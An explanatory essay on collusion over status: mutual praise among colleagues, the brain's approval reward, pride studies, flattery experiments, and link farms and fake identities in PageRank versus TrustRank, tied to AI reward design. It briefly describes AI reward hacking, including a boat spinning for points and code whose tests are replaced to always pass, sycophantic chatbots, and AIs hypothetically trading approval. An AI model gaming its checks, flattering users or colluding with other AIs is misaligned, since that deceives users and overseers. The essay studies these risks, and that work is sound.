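# Collusion over status in human groups, and what it means for AI rewarded by approval

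## How a group can cheat a reward that comes from approval

Collusion over status is the trading of praise, votes, citations or other marks of approval among people who have not earned them. It can arise wherever people gain from the good opinion of others, and two people are enough to start it. For example, Anna and Ben work in the same department. Anna calls Ben's reports excellent in meetings and in front of their manager, whether or not she has read them, and Ben does the same for her. Both enjoy the praise and look better than they are without having to write better reports.

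Most people like approval, and it is easy to give, so a group could in principle keep all its members happy by praising them whatever they did. Some groups have tried this, but most do not live that way. Why they don't is a question about human nature and institutions. It has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence too, because a few researchers use the human liking for approval as a model for what a future AI might want.

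### Rewards and how to cheat them

A *reward function* is the part of a learning system, brain or AI, that scores what is happening as good or bad and so shapes what the system comes to want. In a program that learns a video game, it might be a single line of code that gives a reward of one for every point. The program tries things and does more of whatever tended to come just before a high score. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that if someone sets the reward function of MuZero, a game-playing program, to always return zero, the program will produce random moves forever.

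Byrnes thinks the brain has a reward function too, with dozens of entries such as "pain is bad" and "eating when hungry is good". Reward here means a signal inside the head. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he explains that cheese is not a reward, but eating it will probably set off reward signals in a hungry mouse. An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains why evolution would need such signals. Survival and reproduction come too late for an animal to learn from, so evolution made more immediate things rewarding, such as food, warmth, play and the company of others. Approval seems to belong on that list. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history, and have started norms spreading from person to person.

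Approval that builds up around someone becomes *prestige*, the status that others give freely out of admiration rather than fear. Prestige is easier to fake than status won by fear. If two friends agree to admire each other, the result looks much like real admiration to outsiders, but they would gain nothing by agreeing to fear each other.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward without doing what the reward exists to encourage. The usual example is a boat-racing game called Coast Runners, in which an AI racked up points by spinning its boat in circles instead of following the course, as its programmers wanted. Byrnes retells this story in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) and gives another example from programming. If an AI earns points when its code passes a set of tests, it can replace the tests with a line that always reports success. *EvalSafetyGap*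 (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, similarly defines reward hacking as improving the measured objective by exploiting something the measure left out, without improving the intended outcome.

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put this into symbols. Let $x$ be a task and $y$ the system's answer. Write $r^{*}$ for how good the answer really is, by the lights of the people who set the task, and $\tilde{r}$ for the score that it gets. The difference is what they call the proxy gap:

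$$\Delta(x,y) = r^{*}(x,y) - \tilde{r}(x,y)$$

Early in training, the score and the real quality tend to rise together. With more training they diverge, because the system finds answers that the score overrates. This is Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In Anna and Ben's department, $r^{*}$ is the quality of the reports and $\tilde{r}$ is what the manager hears about them. Wang and colleagues count it as hacking only when real quality goes down as the score goes up, which is stricter than the plain definition. Anna's reports may not get worse as soon as the praise begins, but they probably will once she notices that effort no longer makes any difference.

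The phrase "exists to encourage" needs some care when applied to a brain, since nobody designed the brain with a purpose in mind. A fair reading is that approval usually went to people who were skilled, useful or trustworthy, so a liking for approval pushed people to develop those qualities. Approval that goes to anyone who returns it no longer depends on them.

The boat exploited a badly written rule, but Anna's rule, which is to feel good when a colleague thinks well of her work, may be sound. The problem is that her colleague praises her work in return for her praise. She couldn't do this alone, because each of them controls the other's score. *Collusive hacking* is reward hacking by a group whose members raise one another's reward by trading unearned approval.

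Praise in the department can reward Anna in two ways. She enjoys it when Ben praises her, and the praise may help her get something else, such as a promotion. Most evidence of collusion concerns the second reward, because journals, schools and sports federations record citations, grades and scores, but nobody records pleasure. A ring of professors who swap citations to get promoted shows that people can fake signs of approval, but not that the faked signs feel good.

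There is some evidence that people value compliments even when giving them takes no effort. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran five studies, with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations, on sycophantic chatbots, which affirm whatever the user already believes. The chatbots immediately gave people the kind of emotional support and boost to self-esteem that they associate with close friends and family. After three weeks of such conversations, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. But these participants had not given or promised anything in return for the compliments, and someone who knows that a compliment is part of a trade may well enjoy it less.

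### Deals, inflation and honest esteem

Anna and Ben may explicitly agree to praise each other's work. The deal can also be unspoken, as long as each would stop praising the other if the praise weren't returned, but an unspoken deal is much harder to prove.

Ratings can also rise without any deal. Suppose every manager in the department has learned that a lukewarm assessment brings an argument and a warm one brings thanks. They all write warm ones, and after some years "excellent" means average. This is *tacit inflation*, a general rise in praise or scores that no one has agreed on, which happens because each person who gives them gains by being generous. Since no one arranged it, there is no culprit to punish. A deal moves Anna and Ben ahead of honest colleagues, whereas inflation raises everyone's ratings and mostly destroys information, because the best reports and the middling ones now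 get the same label.

Anna and Ben may be right about each other. People who share a speciality are often the only ones who can judge the work, and they tend to admire the same things. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a man called Bob who loves wine. When Bob comes across someone else who is absorbed in wine, his excitement blends into admiration for that person. Ten people like Bob will praise one another warmly and sincerely, but an outsider who finds wine dull will see a clique.

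A rough formula helps here. Let the praise that Anna gives Ben be

$$P = aQ + bR + c$$

where $Q$ is the quality of Ben's work, $R$ is the praise that he gives her, and $c$ is what she would say about anybody. Honest esteem means a large $a$, a deal means a large $b$, and inflation means a large $c$. The difficulty is that an outsider usually sees only $P$ and $R$, and when both are high, any of the three explanations will fit. Counting mutual compliments therefore settles very little. It takes some change to tell the cases apart. If Ben stops praising Anna, and her praise of him drops although his work is as good as before, they had a deal. If he hands in a bad report and she tells him so, the esteem was honest. If newcomers and rivals get the same warm words as Ben, the department has inflation. Real groups mix all of these, and a friendship that began in honest admiration can harden into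 an obligation without either friend noticing.

### Why the question arises for AI

Byrnes works on the safety of *brain-like AI*, which he calls brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence). This is a hypothetical future AI that learns as the human brain does, by reinforcement learning, which is learning from reward. It would have a model of the world and a reward function, which its programmers could write however they liked. Byrnes considers this choice by far the most important point at which people could influence what such an AI wants. Nobody yet knows what to write. If the programmers write the wrong code, he expects an AI that lies and cheats whenever that benefits it, and does not care whether people live or die.

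He reasons that humans also have a reward function, and many of them turn out honest and kind. So he looks for the innate drives that lead to this. One is what he calls Approval Reward, which fires when someone who matters to us seems to feel good about us. He does not want to copy every human instinct (he would leave out spite, for example), and he expects even his favourite plan to fail, but the alternatives look worse to him.

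The essay in Asterisk shares Byrnes's view that the way the brain steers its own learning holds lessons for AI. Its author proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals into the brain, though he grants that the details of his theory are far from validated. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, also expect powerful AI to learn mainly from its own experience. They would draw rewards from things that an AI can measure in the world, rather than copy social instincts. Byrnes quotes their list of 23 candidates, which includes profit, exam results, energy consumption and "likes", so approval can get into a reward function even when nobody is trying to imitate the brain.

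If an AI finds approval rewarding, and approval from other AIs counts, then a group of AIs might give one another as much approval as they wanted. They could then satisfy the drive that was supposed to make them honest and helpful without being either. Humans have some version of this drive, and most of them don't spend their lives in circles of mutual praise, so something must be holding them back. Anyone who wants to copy the drive into an AI would want to know whether this restraint is part of the drive or comes from the world around it, because if it comes from the world, copying the drive would not copy the restraint.

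Brain-like AI does not exist yet, and developers train today's language models differently. A model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. It picks up human ways of behaving, including some that go with wanting approval, as Byrnes notes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). An AI that learned from reward alone would show none of this behaviour unless its programmers wrote it in. Developers then adjust the language model with rewards, and Wang and colleagues describe three sources for them. Human raters can compare pairs of answers, while a separate model learns to predict their preferences and supplies the reward. An AI judge can replace the raters, but the reward then inherits the judge's blind spots. Or a program can check the result, for example by running tests on code. In April 2025 Byrnes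 judged that a small but increasing share of a model's abilities came from reward.

Today's models learn partly from the approval of raters and AI judges. Their behavior is evidence about what happens when a learning system optimizes for a judge's verdict, but it is weaker evidence about an AI with a built-in drive to be liked.

### Four questions to ask of any case

How much Anna and Ben can gain by trading false approval depends on whose approval counts, what each loses by giving it, what they still need from other people, and who can see the trade. The same factors apply to a ring of journals or a set of AI agents.

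If anyone's praise counts, two people can keep rewarding each other indefinitely. But if the firm promotes people only on the department head's word, Anna and Ben can't get promoted just by praising each other. They would have to bring in the head, who has more to lose from the arrangement and less to gain. Feeling admired also depends on who gives the praise. Approval Reward, as Byrnes describes it, makes people care most about their friends and idols, so a ring whose members want to feel admired, and not just collect points, must include people they look up to.

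False praise is easy to give, but it usually harms the giver at least a little. The manager listens to Anna because she has been right before, and each false compliment uses up some of that trust. The harm also depends on the prize. If only one promotion is available, praising Ben directly hurts Anna's own chances, and the deal is likely to break down as the decision approaches. If there is no limit on the number of winners, they don't have this reason to break the deal.

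The pair still need a salary from outside. The firm's customers will leave if the reports get bad enough, whatever the department thinks of itself. A poetry circle that covers its own expenses can go on admiring itself for decades. People also have needs that praise can't meet, such as food, because approval is only one of dozens of things the brain's reward function responds to. An AI would have other needs only if its programmers gave it some. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes argues both sides of the issue. His pessimist holds that good behaviour lasts only with "real-world anchors", meaning actual experiences of winning approval or getting caught. His optimist wonders whether programmers could adjust an AI to need fewer of them. Preventing collusion takes a stricter kind of anchor, because Ben's praise is an actual experience of approval but does not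 keep Anna's behaviour good. She needs a source of reward or status that does not depend on the pair's own opinion, such as a judge they cannot recruit or a measured result.

If one manager hears Anna praise Ben on Monday and another hears Ben praise Anna on Thursday, each has heard one good report. Someone who sees both remarks has a reason to ask questions, but also needs the authority to act on the answers and enough knowledge of the work to recognise honest esteem. Anna and Ben have to see the exchange too, because otherwise neither can tell whether the other has kept the bargain. Secrecy can therefore work against them. If the department chose its best report by secret ballot, Ben could promise Anna his vote and then give it to someone else without her finding out.

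## What the human brain counts as approval

When Ben praises Anna, she hears a voice and sees a face turned towards her, and her brain has to turn this into a reward. That is harder to explain than the pleasure of sugar, because the tongue has receptors for sugar but no organ has receptors for esteem. Anna and Ben can keep enjoying empty compliments only if the brain's way of recognising approval is easy to fool. Otherwise, the compliments will soon bore them without a manager having to intervene.

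### From a pleased face to a reward

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes a mechanism for how the news that Ben admires Anna's report sets off a reward in her brain. Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. One, which includes the cortex, the striatum and the amygdala, starts out nearly blank and learns during a person's life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs circuits that the genes lay down, including the reward function. Anna's idea of Ben is a pattern of activity in the learning system. Her genes contain no information about Ben, so no inborn circuit can contain a rule about him. Byrnes therefore has to explain how her learned idea of Ben can affect the inborn reward function.

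Byrnes starts from inborn detectors for other people. They respond to faces, voices and a human way of walking, and any of them can switch on a signal that means roughly "I am thinking of a person". Learning then adds more triggers. Someone who fears spiders gets nervous just from hearing that one is behind the chair, because small learning circuits, which he calls short-term predictors, have linked the idea of a spider to the inborn reaction. In the same way, the person signal can come on when Anna only thinks of Ben.

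Next, her brain estimates what Ben feels. Byrnes suggests that while the person signal is on, her brain stops attending to her own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. The part of the cortex that normally represents her feelings then settles into whatever fits her other thoughts, which are about Ben. If he looks delighted, the pattern for delight becomes active. A short-term predictor passes that pattern on to the hypothalamus, as it learned to do from Anna's own pleasures. Because the person signal is also on, the hypothalamus treats the pleasure as somebody else's.

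What that pleasure is worth to Anna depends on how far she regards Ben as a friend or an enemy. A friend's pleasure is rewarding and an enemy's is unpleasant, so the same circuit can produce both compassion and spite. It also depends on arousal, the brief jump in alertness that comes with noticing someone who matters. In symbols, and leaving out most of the detail, the reward is

$$r = f \cdot a \cdot p$$

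where $p$ is the pleasure that the other person seems to feel (negative for displeasure), $f$ is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and $a$ is arousal. Byrnes compares his neighbour with his boss. He feels warmly towards both, but much more is at stake when he talks to the boss, so $a$ is larger. If the boss causes four times as much arousal, the same smile is worth four times as much.

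This explains why Anna likes to see Ben happy, but not why she wants him to admire her. Byrnes thinks the same circuit explains both. It responds most strongly when someone makes eye contact, turns to face us or says hello, and at those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about us. Over thousands of such encounters, Anna gets most of her reward when people are pleased and thinking about her, so she comes to want that. *Social drives 1* calls this Approval Reward, and uses Sympathy Reward for cases where a friend is happy about something else.

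If he is right, the circuit responds only to how Ben seems to feel. Whether Ben has read the report and what he thinks of its argument have no direct effect on it, so a convincing fake smile works as well as a real one. *Social drives 1* accepts that people can exploit this, because if Anna cares how Ben feels, he has a reason to display feelings that are useful to him, or even to work himself up into having them.

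We care more about some people's approval than others'. Byrnes used to think that we crave people's admiration in proportion to how much we admire them, but he now thinks it depends mostly on how much is at stake in dealing with them. His nine-year-old works tirelessly to impress his parents, but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. So if Ben has a say in Anna's promotion, his opinion will excite her even if she doesn't look up to him and he knows little about reports.

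All of this is a hypothesis, and nobody has found the neuron groups it requires. Byrnes guesses that several of them lie in the middle part of the hypothalamus. He is sure of the division into two systems and of the inborn detectors, but he calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". The evidence from animals is thin. He cites Bartal and colleagues (2014), who found that rats free other rats from restraints only when the two are on friendly terms, but he adds that a rat may simply find a happy squeak rewarding. To look for the circuit, he would find the brainstem's face detector and then study the cells it connects to one by one.

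### Imagined approval and pride

People can also get a reward by thinking. An hour after a confusing remark from someone important, a person may realise that it was a compliment and feel pleased. *Social drives 1* explains why evolution would allow this. If a spider frightened people only while they could see it, closing their eyes would end the fear but not the danger. The inborn reaction therefore has to extend to situations that merely resemble the original one. So Anna can imagine Ben enjoying her report and get a faint version of the reward his actual praise would give her.

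Byrnes thinks that people imagine things almost constantly, because imagining is quick and takes little effort. He would not be surprised if an ordinary person's attention turned briefly to how they look to others 10,000 times a day, mostly unnoticed, though that number is a guess. His best evidence is that when someone he respects compliments one of his blog posts, he feels a strong urge to reread it, even though doing so is a waste of time. He thinks he does this because he is half imagining that person enjoying each paragraph. He describes pride as the pleasure that people get from these brief moments of imagined approval.

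He uses the same idea to explain self-image. Suppose Anna likes reading in bed and walking alone. If her friends admire walkers, she will enjoy thinking of herself as one, and will come to treat the walk as what she really wants and the book as a bad habit. Among bookish friends, she would do the reverse. Her friends' opinions therefore affect what she wants to want, and even how she would change herself if she could. Sometimes the admired person comes first and sometimes the desire does, but in both cases the people whose approval counts need not be respectable. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, so they can be proud of things their parents punish.

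Anna can imagine applause whenever she likes, but she still has reason to seek Ben's approval, because the imagined version is weaker and depends on predictors that learn from real encounters. If Ben looks disappointed every time he reads one of her reports, imagining his delight should gradually become less rewarding. In a pact of mutual praise he never looks disappointed, so she can keep enjoying his imagined delight as well as his actual praise.

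### Pride follows the local audience

Psychologists have measured how closely pride follows other people's opinions. Sznycer, Al-Shawaf and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-cultural regularities in the cognitive architecture of pride*, start from the idea that pride evolved to help people predict, before they put effort into something, how much others would value it. They wrote 25 short descriptions of acts and traits, such as being trustworthy or having many unique skills, and gave them to people in 16 countries. After they removed inattentive participants, 1,348 remained. Some rated, from 1 to 7, how positively they would view a person of their own age and sex who fitted each description. The others rated how much pride they would feel if it fitted them.

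The researchers then compared the average pride for each description with the average esteem. Within countries, the correlation averaged 0.82 and ranged from 0.72 to 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. Pride in one country also correlated with esteem in the others, at 0.75. Excitement, amusement and happiness did not follow esteem this way.

People in these 16 countries watch many of the same films and share many norms, which could explain the agreement. So Sznycer, Xygalatas and colleagues gave a shorter list of ten descriptions to 567 adults in ten small communities, including semi-nomadic herders in Tuva, Russia, and farmers in Ecuador and Morocco (*Invariances in the architecture of pride across small-scale societies*, 2018). Pride still followed local esteem, with an average correlation of 0.66. Its correlation with the other communities' values was only 0.29.

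Cohen, Chun and Sznycer (2020), in *Do pride and shame track the evaluative psychology of audiences?*, repeated the original test on 81 students in Hawaii, after registering their hypotheses and their plan of analysis. They found a correlation of 0.90. A few of their averages give a feel for the data:

| Description | Esteem from others | Pride |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 6.74 | 6.15 |
| People love your sense of humour | 5.98 | 5.90 |
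| Finished first in a marathon | 5.40 | 6.03 |
| Wealthy | 4.48 | 4.56 |
| Tallest among your friends | 3.76 | 2.74 |
| Knocked out an opponent in a public fight | 3.14 | 3.77 |

Different people rated pride and esteem, so nobody could have matched the two sets of answers on purpose. But everyone was imagining a scene, and both groups may have been judging how good it is to be trustworthy, with no audience in mind. The results for the other emotions make this less likely but don't rule it out. The ratings also don't help us choose between two theories of where pride comes from. Sznycer's teams regard pride as a system that evolved for this job, while Byrnes treats it as a by-product of the approval circuit, and pride and esteem would rise together under either theory.

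Where communities have little contact with each other, people's pride fits their neighbours' values (0.66) far better than it fits those of strangers (0.29). So a group that trades praise and comes to admire something worthless will probably end up with members who are proud of it. There may be a limit to how far a group can change what it admires, because even the weaker figure suggests that some things earn respect almost everywhere.

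Sznycer and colleagues also describe a limit on pride. People whose pride exceeds the value others place on them will boast and demand too much, and audiences will think less of them. Some people will always claim more status than they have, but repeated dealings should restrict how much they can get away with. This limit sometimes fails. Estrada (2018), in *The Value of Pride*, quotes John Tooby, one of the researchers, on people who become "intoxicated" with their own value to others and feel free to exploit them. The limit also works mainly against boasting, and Anna leaves that to Ben. Listeners have much less reason to resent praise from a third party, which is one reason two people who want to look good are better off working together.

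### Sincere praise against flattery

The pride studies asked people what they would feel. Brain scans offer another kind of evidence, though it is less direct than it may seem. Keise Izuma and colleagues, in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (2008), scanned 19 people while they won money and while they learned that others thought well of them. Both activated overlapping parts of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to many kinds of reward. The researchers took this as support for the idea that the brain values very different things in a common currency. *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* describes a similar experiment, which compared winnings in a card game with flattering words that participants believed others had chosen to describe them. The nucleus accumbens is part of the striatum, and its response to gains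 in a participant's own reputation, relative to gains for others, predicted that participant's use of social media.

The brain may treat imagined approval as a reward. Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2009), in *The roles of the medial prefrontal cortex and striatum in reputation processing*, showed 26 people statements such as "I never drop litter on the street" and asked how well each one described them. In half of the sessions, the participants saw two observers on the screen and believed that they were watching from the next room. In the other half, they saw two empty chairs. The observers were actors and never praised anybody, but the striatum was strongly active when participants answered in front of them. An area at the front of the brain that helps people to think about what others think of them was also strongly active. This fits the idea that imagined approval is rewarding, but the striatum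 also responds when someone only expects a reward, so the scans can't show whether the participants were enjoying a good reputation or hoping for one.

Unlike these experiments, *Sincere praise and flattery* (Fujiwara, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2023) compared earned praise with unearned praise. Students in a scanner looked for a letter T hidden among Ls as quickly as they could, and a cartoon face commented after each attempt. A face of one colour gave honest feedback, displaying "Excellent! Nice" when a correct answer was faster than the student's own recent average and "Excellent! But slow" when it was not. A face of another colour praised correct answers in the same glowing words however long they took, and a third showed only a row of Xs. The students had learned beforehand which colour gave which kind of feedback.

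The students preferred the honest face to the flatterer, and its comments made them happier, although it called them slow about half of the time. They also liked the flatterer better than the row of Xs. Among the 31 students with usable scans, the right nucleus accumbens was more active during honest praise than during flattery. The researchers found no difference between the two in the other four reward regions they examined or in a search of the whole brain. Neither kind of praise produced clearly different activity from the Xs in any of the five regions.

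Unearned praise therefore still seems to have some value, but less than earned praise. Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the flatterer said the same thing almost every time and the students may just have got used to it. The flatterer was also a cartoon face with no motive. Fujiwara and colleagues acknowledge that real flattery usually has one, and that their experiment left out the relationship between the two people.

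The older studies they review have conflicting results. In one, flattery made a salesperson seem less trustworthy and customers less willing to buy. But Chan and Sengupta (2010) found that flattery persuaded people even when they could tell it was insincere, and Fogg and Nass (1997) found that flattery from a computer could make people as willing to do a task as sincere praise did.

Byrnes's explanation of a different behaviour may help make sense of this. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside will stay anxious even though they know it can't get out, because the knowledge doesn't immediately switch off the inborn reaction. He thinks this is why people hesitate to break a norm even when they are certain nobody will find out. A compliment may work the same way. Anna can know that Ben owes her a compliment and still feel a little pleased when he gives it. None of these studies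 followed people for long enough to find out how long that pleasure would last over years of such compliments.

Flattering chatbots are an odd case for the theory. A chatbot can't make eye contact and has little power over its user's life, so its approval should cause little arousal and be worth little. Yet flattering chatbots raised participants' self-esteem in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues. Perhaps the words are enough like a friend's to trigger the same predictors. A chatbot is also available at any hour, for as long as the user likes, so many small rewards can add up. Byrnes mentions that everyone may become addicted to sycophantic digital friends. Even that would not show that people enjoy praise they know to be empty, since many users may believe the chatbot has judged them fairly.

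### How people avoid disapproval

The same circuit also punishes Anna when someone who matters to her is displeased with her, because $p$ is then negative and so is the reward. This should keep her honest, but Byrnes points out several ways to escape it. The displeasure hurts only if she pays attention to the critic, sees him as a friend and as someone important, and notices that he is displeased. She can therefore think about something else, or decide that he is jealous, that he is a nobody, or that he secretly liked the report. Each of these thoughts brings relief, so she has a motive to find reasons for believing it. If she can't, she can find other friends. Byrnes says that if his friends disapproved of his interests, he would stop discussing those interests with them, and might drift away and find friends who thought his interests were cool.

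The cartoon-face experiment contains a hint that people protect themselves from bad news by not listening. Before the scan, Fujiwara and colleagues gave the students a questionnaire that measures how much a person seeks praise. The students with high scores showed less of the usual preference for the honest face. When the honest face told them they had been slow, a brain area that helps direct attention was less active in them than in the other students. The researchers suspect that these students were ignoring the bad news, but the result was exploratory and came from a small group.

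Byrnes's account also gives reason to doubt that collusion will die out by itself. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggests that we come to see people as friends partly because good things happen when they are around. If so, each compliment from Ben makes him a little more of a friend, which raises $f$ and makes his next compliment more rewarding. The critic's $f$ falls with each complaint. Once it drops below zero, multiplying it by his displeasure, which is also negative, gives a positive reward, so annoying him becomes fun. Criticism from outside then no longer restrains the pair and may even encourage them.

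Powerful people are especially exposed to flattery. They can choose who surrounds them, and flatterers are pleasant company. Their subordinates also have an Approval Reward, which makes them unusually keen to please someone important. Byrnes considers himself frank and independent-minded, but on the few occasions when he has talked to famous people he admires, he felt a strong pull to make them immediately happy and impressed with him. A powerful person can therefore end up among flatterers without having chosen any, and many of those flatterers will be sincere.

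It is still somewhat puzzling that most people don't avoid criticism completely. *Social drives 1* raises the same puzzle about sympathy, since looking away from a suffering friend would spare us pain, yet we often look. Byrnes explains this partly by anxiety, which draws our attention back to whatever we would like to ignore, and partly by love, a general interest in other people, and the wish to be seen as compassionate. Criticism probably holds our attention in similar ways. Most people know what it is like to lie awake over one hostile remark on a day full of kind ones. Wanting to be seen as someone who takes criticism well can also keep us listening, but only among people who admire that.

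### What has to come from other people

Anna has some protection of her own. She probably enjoys praise less when she can tell it's automatic, praise from people who don't matter to her hardly registers, and worry stops her from ignoring all her critics.

This protects her quite well against a stranger who compliments everybody, but it does little against Ben, whom she likes and whose opinion affects her career. After a year of pleasant exchanges, he may have become fond of her. His smile would then pass any test of sincerity, even though the reports are as bad as ever. If Byrnes is right, the circuit in her brain never had a way to check the reports. It responded to whether Ben was pleased with her, so the quality of the reports mattered only if it affected how pleased he was.

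Approval rewards good work only if it comes from people who are displeased by bad work. These are usually people who lose something by it, such as a customer who acts on a wrong figure or a colleague who has to correct it. Anna must also be unable to drop them, since they will often be unpleasant company. She can stop having lunch with a critical friend, but she can't avoid her department head, and as long as the head decides on her promotion, Anna's brain will treat that opinion as important. The department head is in the same position with her own superiors. Someone at the top of an organisation may have no superior to fear, and will hear honest criticism only if they, or the people who gave them the job, have made it safe to offer.

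## Link farms and the arithmetic of mutual endorsement

A department head's opinion counts for more than a trainee's, partly because so many other people respect the head. Those people's respect matters in turn because others respect them. Since status depends on the status of the people who grant it, a small ring of people who endorse one another might hope to gain a lot. That gain is hard to measure in an office but easy to measure on the web, where a link is a public endorsement and search engines turn links into scores. Website owners soon began to build *link farms*, groups of pages that link to one another only to raise their scores.

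### Two pages that nobody has heard of

The best-known scoring rule is PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, published in 1998. It treats a page as important if important pages link to it. With a small change of notation, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, give the score of a page $p$ as

$$r(p) = d \sum_{q \to p} \frac{r(q)}{\omega(q)} + \frac{1-d}{N}$$

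Here $N$ is the number of pages on the web, the sum covers every page $q$ that links to $p$, and $\omega(q)$ is the number of links on page $q$. The damping factor $d$ is usually 0.85, so each page passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to. Every page also gets a small baseline of $0.15/N$, even if no page links to it.

Suppose Anna puts up a page and nobody links to it. The sum is empty, so she has only the baseline, $0.15/N$. Ben's page is in the same position. Now they link to each other and to nothing else. If $x$ is the score of each page, then

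$$x = 0.85x + \frac{0.15}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{1}{N}$$

Each page now scores about 6.7 times as much as before, with no outside endorsement. If every page on the web links to something, all the scores add up to 1, so Anna and Ben's two unknown pages now have the average score for the whole web, $1/N$.

A page's score is the share of time that an imaginary web surfer spends on it. She clicks links at random, and at each step there is a 15% chance that she gets bored and jumps to a page chosen at random from the whole web. She hardly ever lands on Anna's page, but when she does, she can only click through to Ben's page and back again. On average, she makes 6.7 page views before she gets bored, all on these two pages.

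A ban on direct swaps would not help. If Anna links to Ben, Ben to Carla and Carla to Anna, no two of them have traded links, but each page still scores $1/N$.

Zhang, Goel and colleagues (2004), in *Making Eigenvector-Based Reputation Systems Robust to Collusion*, took up the problem of groups that manipulate scores like these. The formula itself sets a limit on what a group can gain. Let $R$ be the combined score of a ring of $k$ pages, and let $E$ be the score that outside pages send towards it. If the members link only to one another, then

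$$R = d(R + E) + \frac{(1-d)k}{N}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R = \frac{1}{1-d}\left(dE + \frac{(1-d)k}{N}\right)$$

The bracketed term is the total the members would have if none of their own links ever led back to them. Collusion can therefore multiply a ring's total by at most $1/(1-d)$, or about 6.7, however the members arrange their links. Anna and Ben reach this limit with one link each.

Link exchanges can inflate the rank of popular pages too. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008) report in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time* that a page can often multiply its PageRank by three or four by exchanging links with a single partner and linking to no other page. The formula gives a factor of 3.6 for a page with many incoming links whose partner has no others. This factor is smaller than Anna's, but it applies to a much higher starting PageRank.

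### Fake identities

Anna doesn't need Ben, because she can make a second page herself. Computer scientists call such fake identities *sybils*. Suppose she makes 100 empty pages that all link to her real one, which links back to all of them. Her real page then scores about $46.5/N$, or 310 times what it scored alone. The combined score of the 101 pages is still only 6.7 times what they would have had separately, but almost half of it now belongs to the one page she cares about. The limit on collusion therefore gives little protection when anyone can create new members freely.

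Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no formula can solve this if it is symmetric, meaning that it treats all members alike and looks only at who endorses whom. Anna could copy the entire web, page by page and link by link, and put the copy next to the original. Both halves would have the same pattern of links, so a symmetric formula would have to give her copy of the top-ranked page the same score as the original, putting Anna in joint first place.

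Cheng and Friedman set a strict standard. As Hopcroft and Sheldon point out, a rule fails it if even one member can improve their rank at all by inventing identities. But these rules also fail a weaker standard. In *Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (2018), Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues ask how much a spammer has to spend for each unit of score. In their model, new pages are free, taking over an existing page requires money or effort, and a few trusted pages can't be taken over. They use the same trick of copying the whole web, though nobody would really do this. Under any rule, either the original or the copy gets at least half of the total score, and it could be the copy. A spammer can therefore get half of all the status on the web for free if the rule makes no use of the trusted pages.

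Cheng and Friedman also found conditions under which asymmetric rules, which follow paths or flows of trust through the network, can resist fake identities. In a flow-based rule, trust runs like water from one chosen member, through pipes of limited width, to everyone else. Ben can attach as many fake friends to himself as he likes, but no honest person endorses them, so any trust that reaches them has already come through Ben and they can't bring him any more.

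### Starting from trusted pages

PageRank needs only one change to make it start from chosen members. Instead of giving every page a baseline, the search engine gives it only to a set of pages that someone has checked. Our surfer now always jumps back to a trusted page when she gets bored. For Anna and Ben, the equation becomes

$$x = 0.85x + 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = 0$$

Anna and Ben's links would still multiply any score they had, but they now have none, and neither do the 100 empty pages. The trusted pages anchor the scores because their baseline does not depend on what Anna and Ben think of each other.

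Gyöngyi and colleagues tried this method, which they called TrustRank, on the 31 million sites that the search engine AltaVista had indexed by August 2003. It relies on the observation that good pages seldom link to bad ones. To compare it with ordinary PageRank, they ranked all the sites by each method and divided each ranking into 20 groups. The first group held the top 86 sites and the second held the next 665. They checked a sample of sites by hand. Almost 20% of the usable sample in the second PageRank group was spam, and the share rose to 50% in lower groups. The top five TrustRank groups contained virtually no spam. TrustRank's advantage was much smaller lower down. In its top ten groups, 86% of the sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample.

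Gyöngyi did most of the work of choosing the trusted sites himself, after watching professional spam hunters to learn how they worked. A program first selected 25,000 candidates from which a surfer could reach many other sites. Spam was especially common among the top candidates because spammers had copied a well-known web directory in full. The researchers dropped every candidate that no major directory listed, which left about 7,900, then examined the top 1,250 and kept 178. To qualify, a site also had to belong to an identifiable authority, such as a government body, a university or a company. The manual checking for the study took weeks.

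A method like this favours whatever its judge already knows. A good amateur site could not be one of the 178, and it could earn a score only if a chain of links led to it from one of them. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links at all, so they scored zero, whatever their quality. PageRank does little for such sites either, since it gives them all the same minimal score. Gyöngyi, the judge, also could not assess 43 of the 1,000 sites in the sample, mostly East Asian ones with no English translation.

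An anchor also fails if the trusted pages, or the pages they lead to, link to spam or leave out honest pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues illustrate this with a toy web of seven pages. One honest page scores zero because nobody links to it. A spam page scores 0.13, higher than one of the honest pages, because a good page links to it. An expert had already marked that page as spam, but the method only withholds its baseline score and still lets it gain score through links. Spammers therefore try to get links from good sites by posting comments on open message boards or setting up a "honey pot", a useful page with hidden links to spam.

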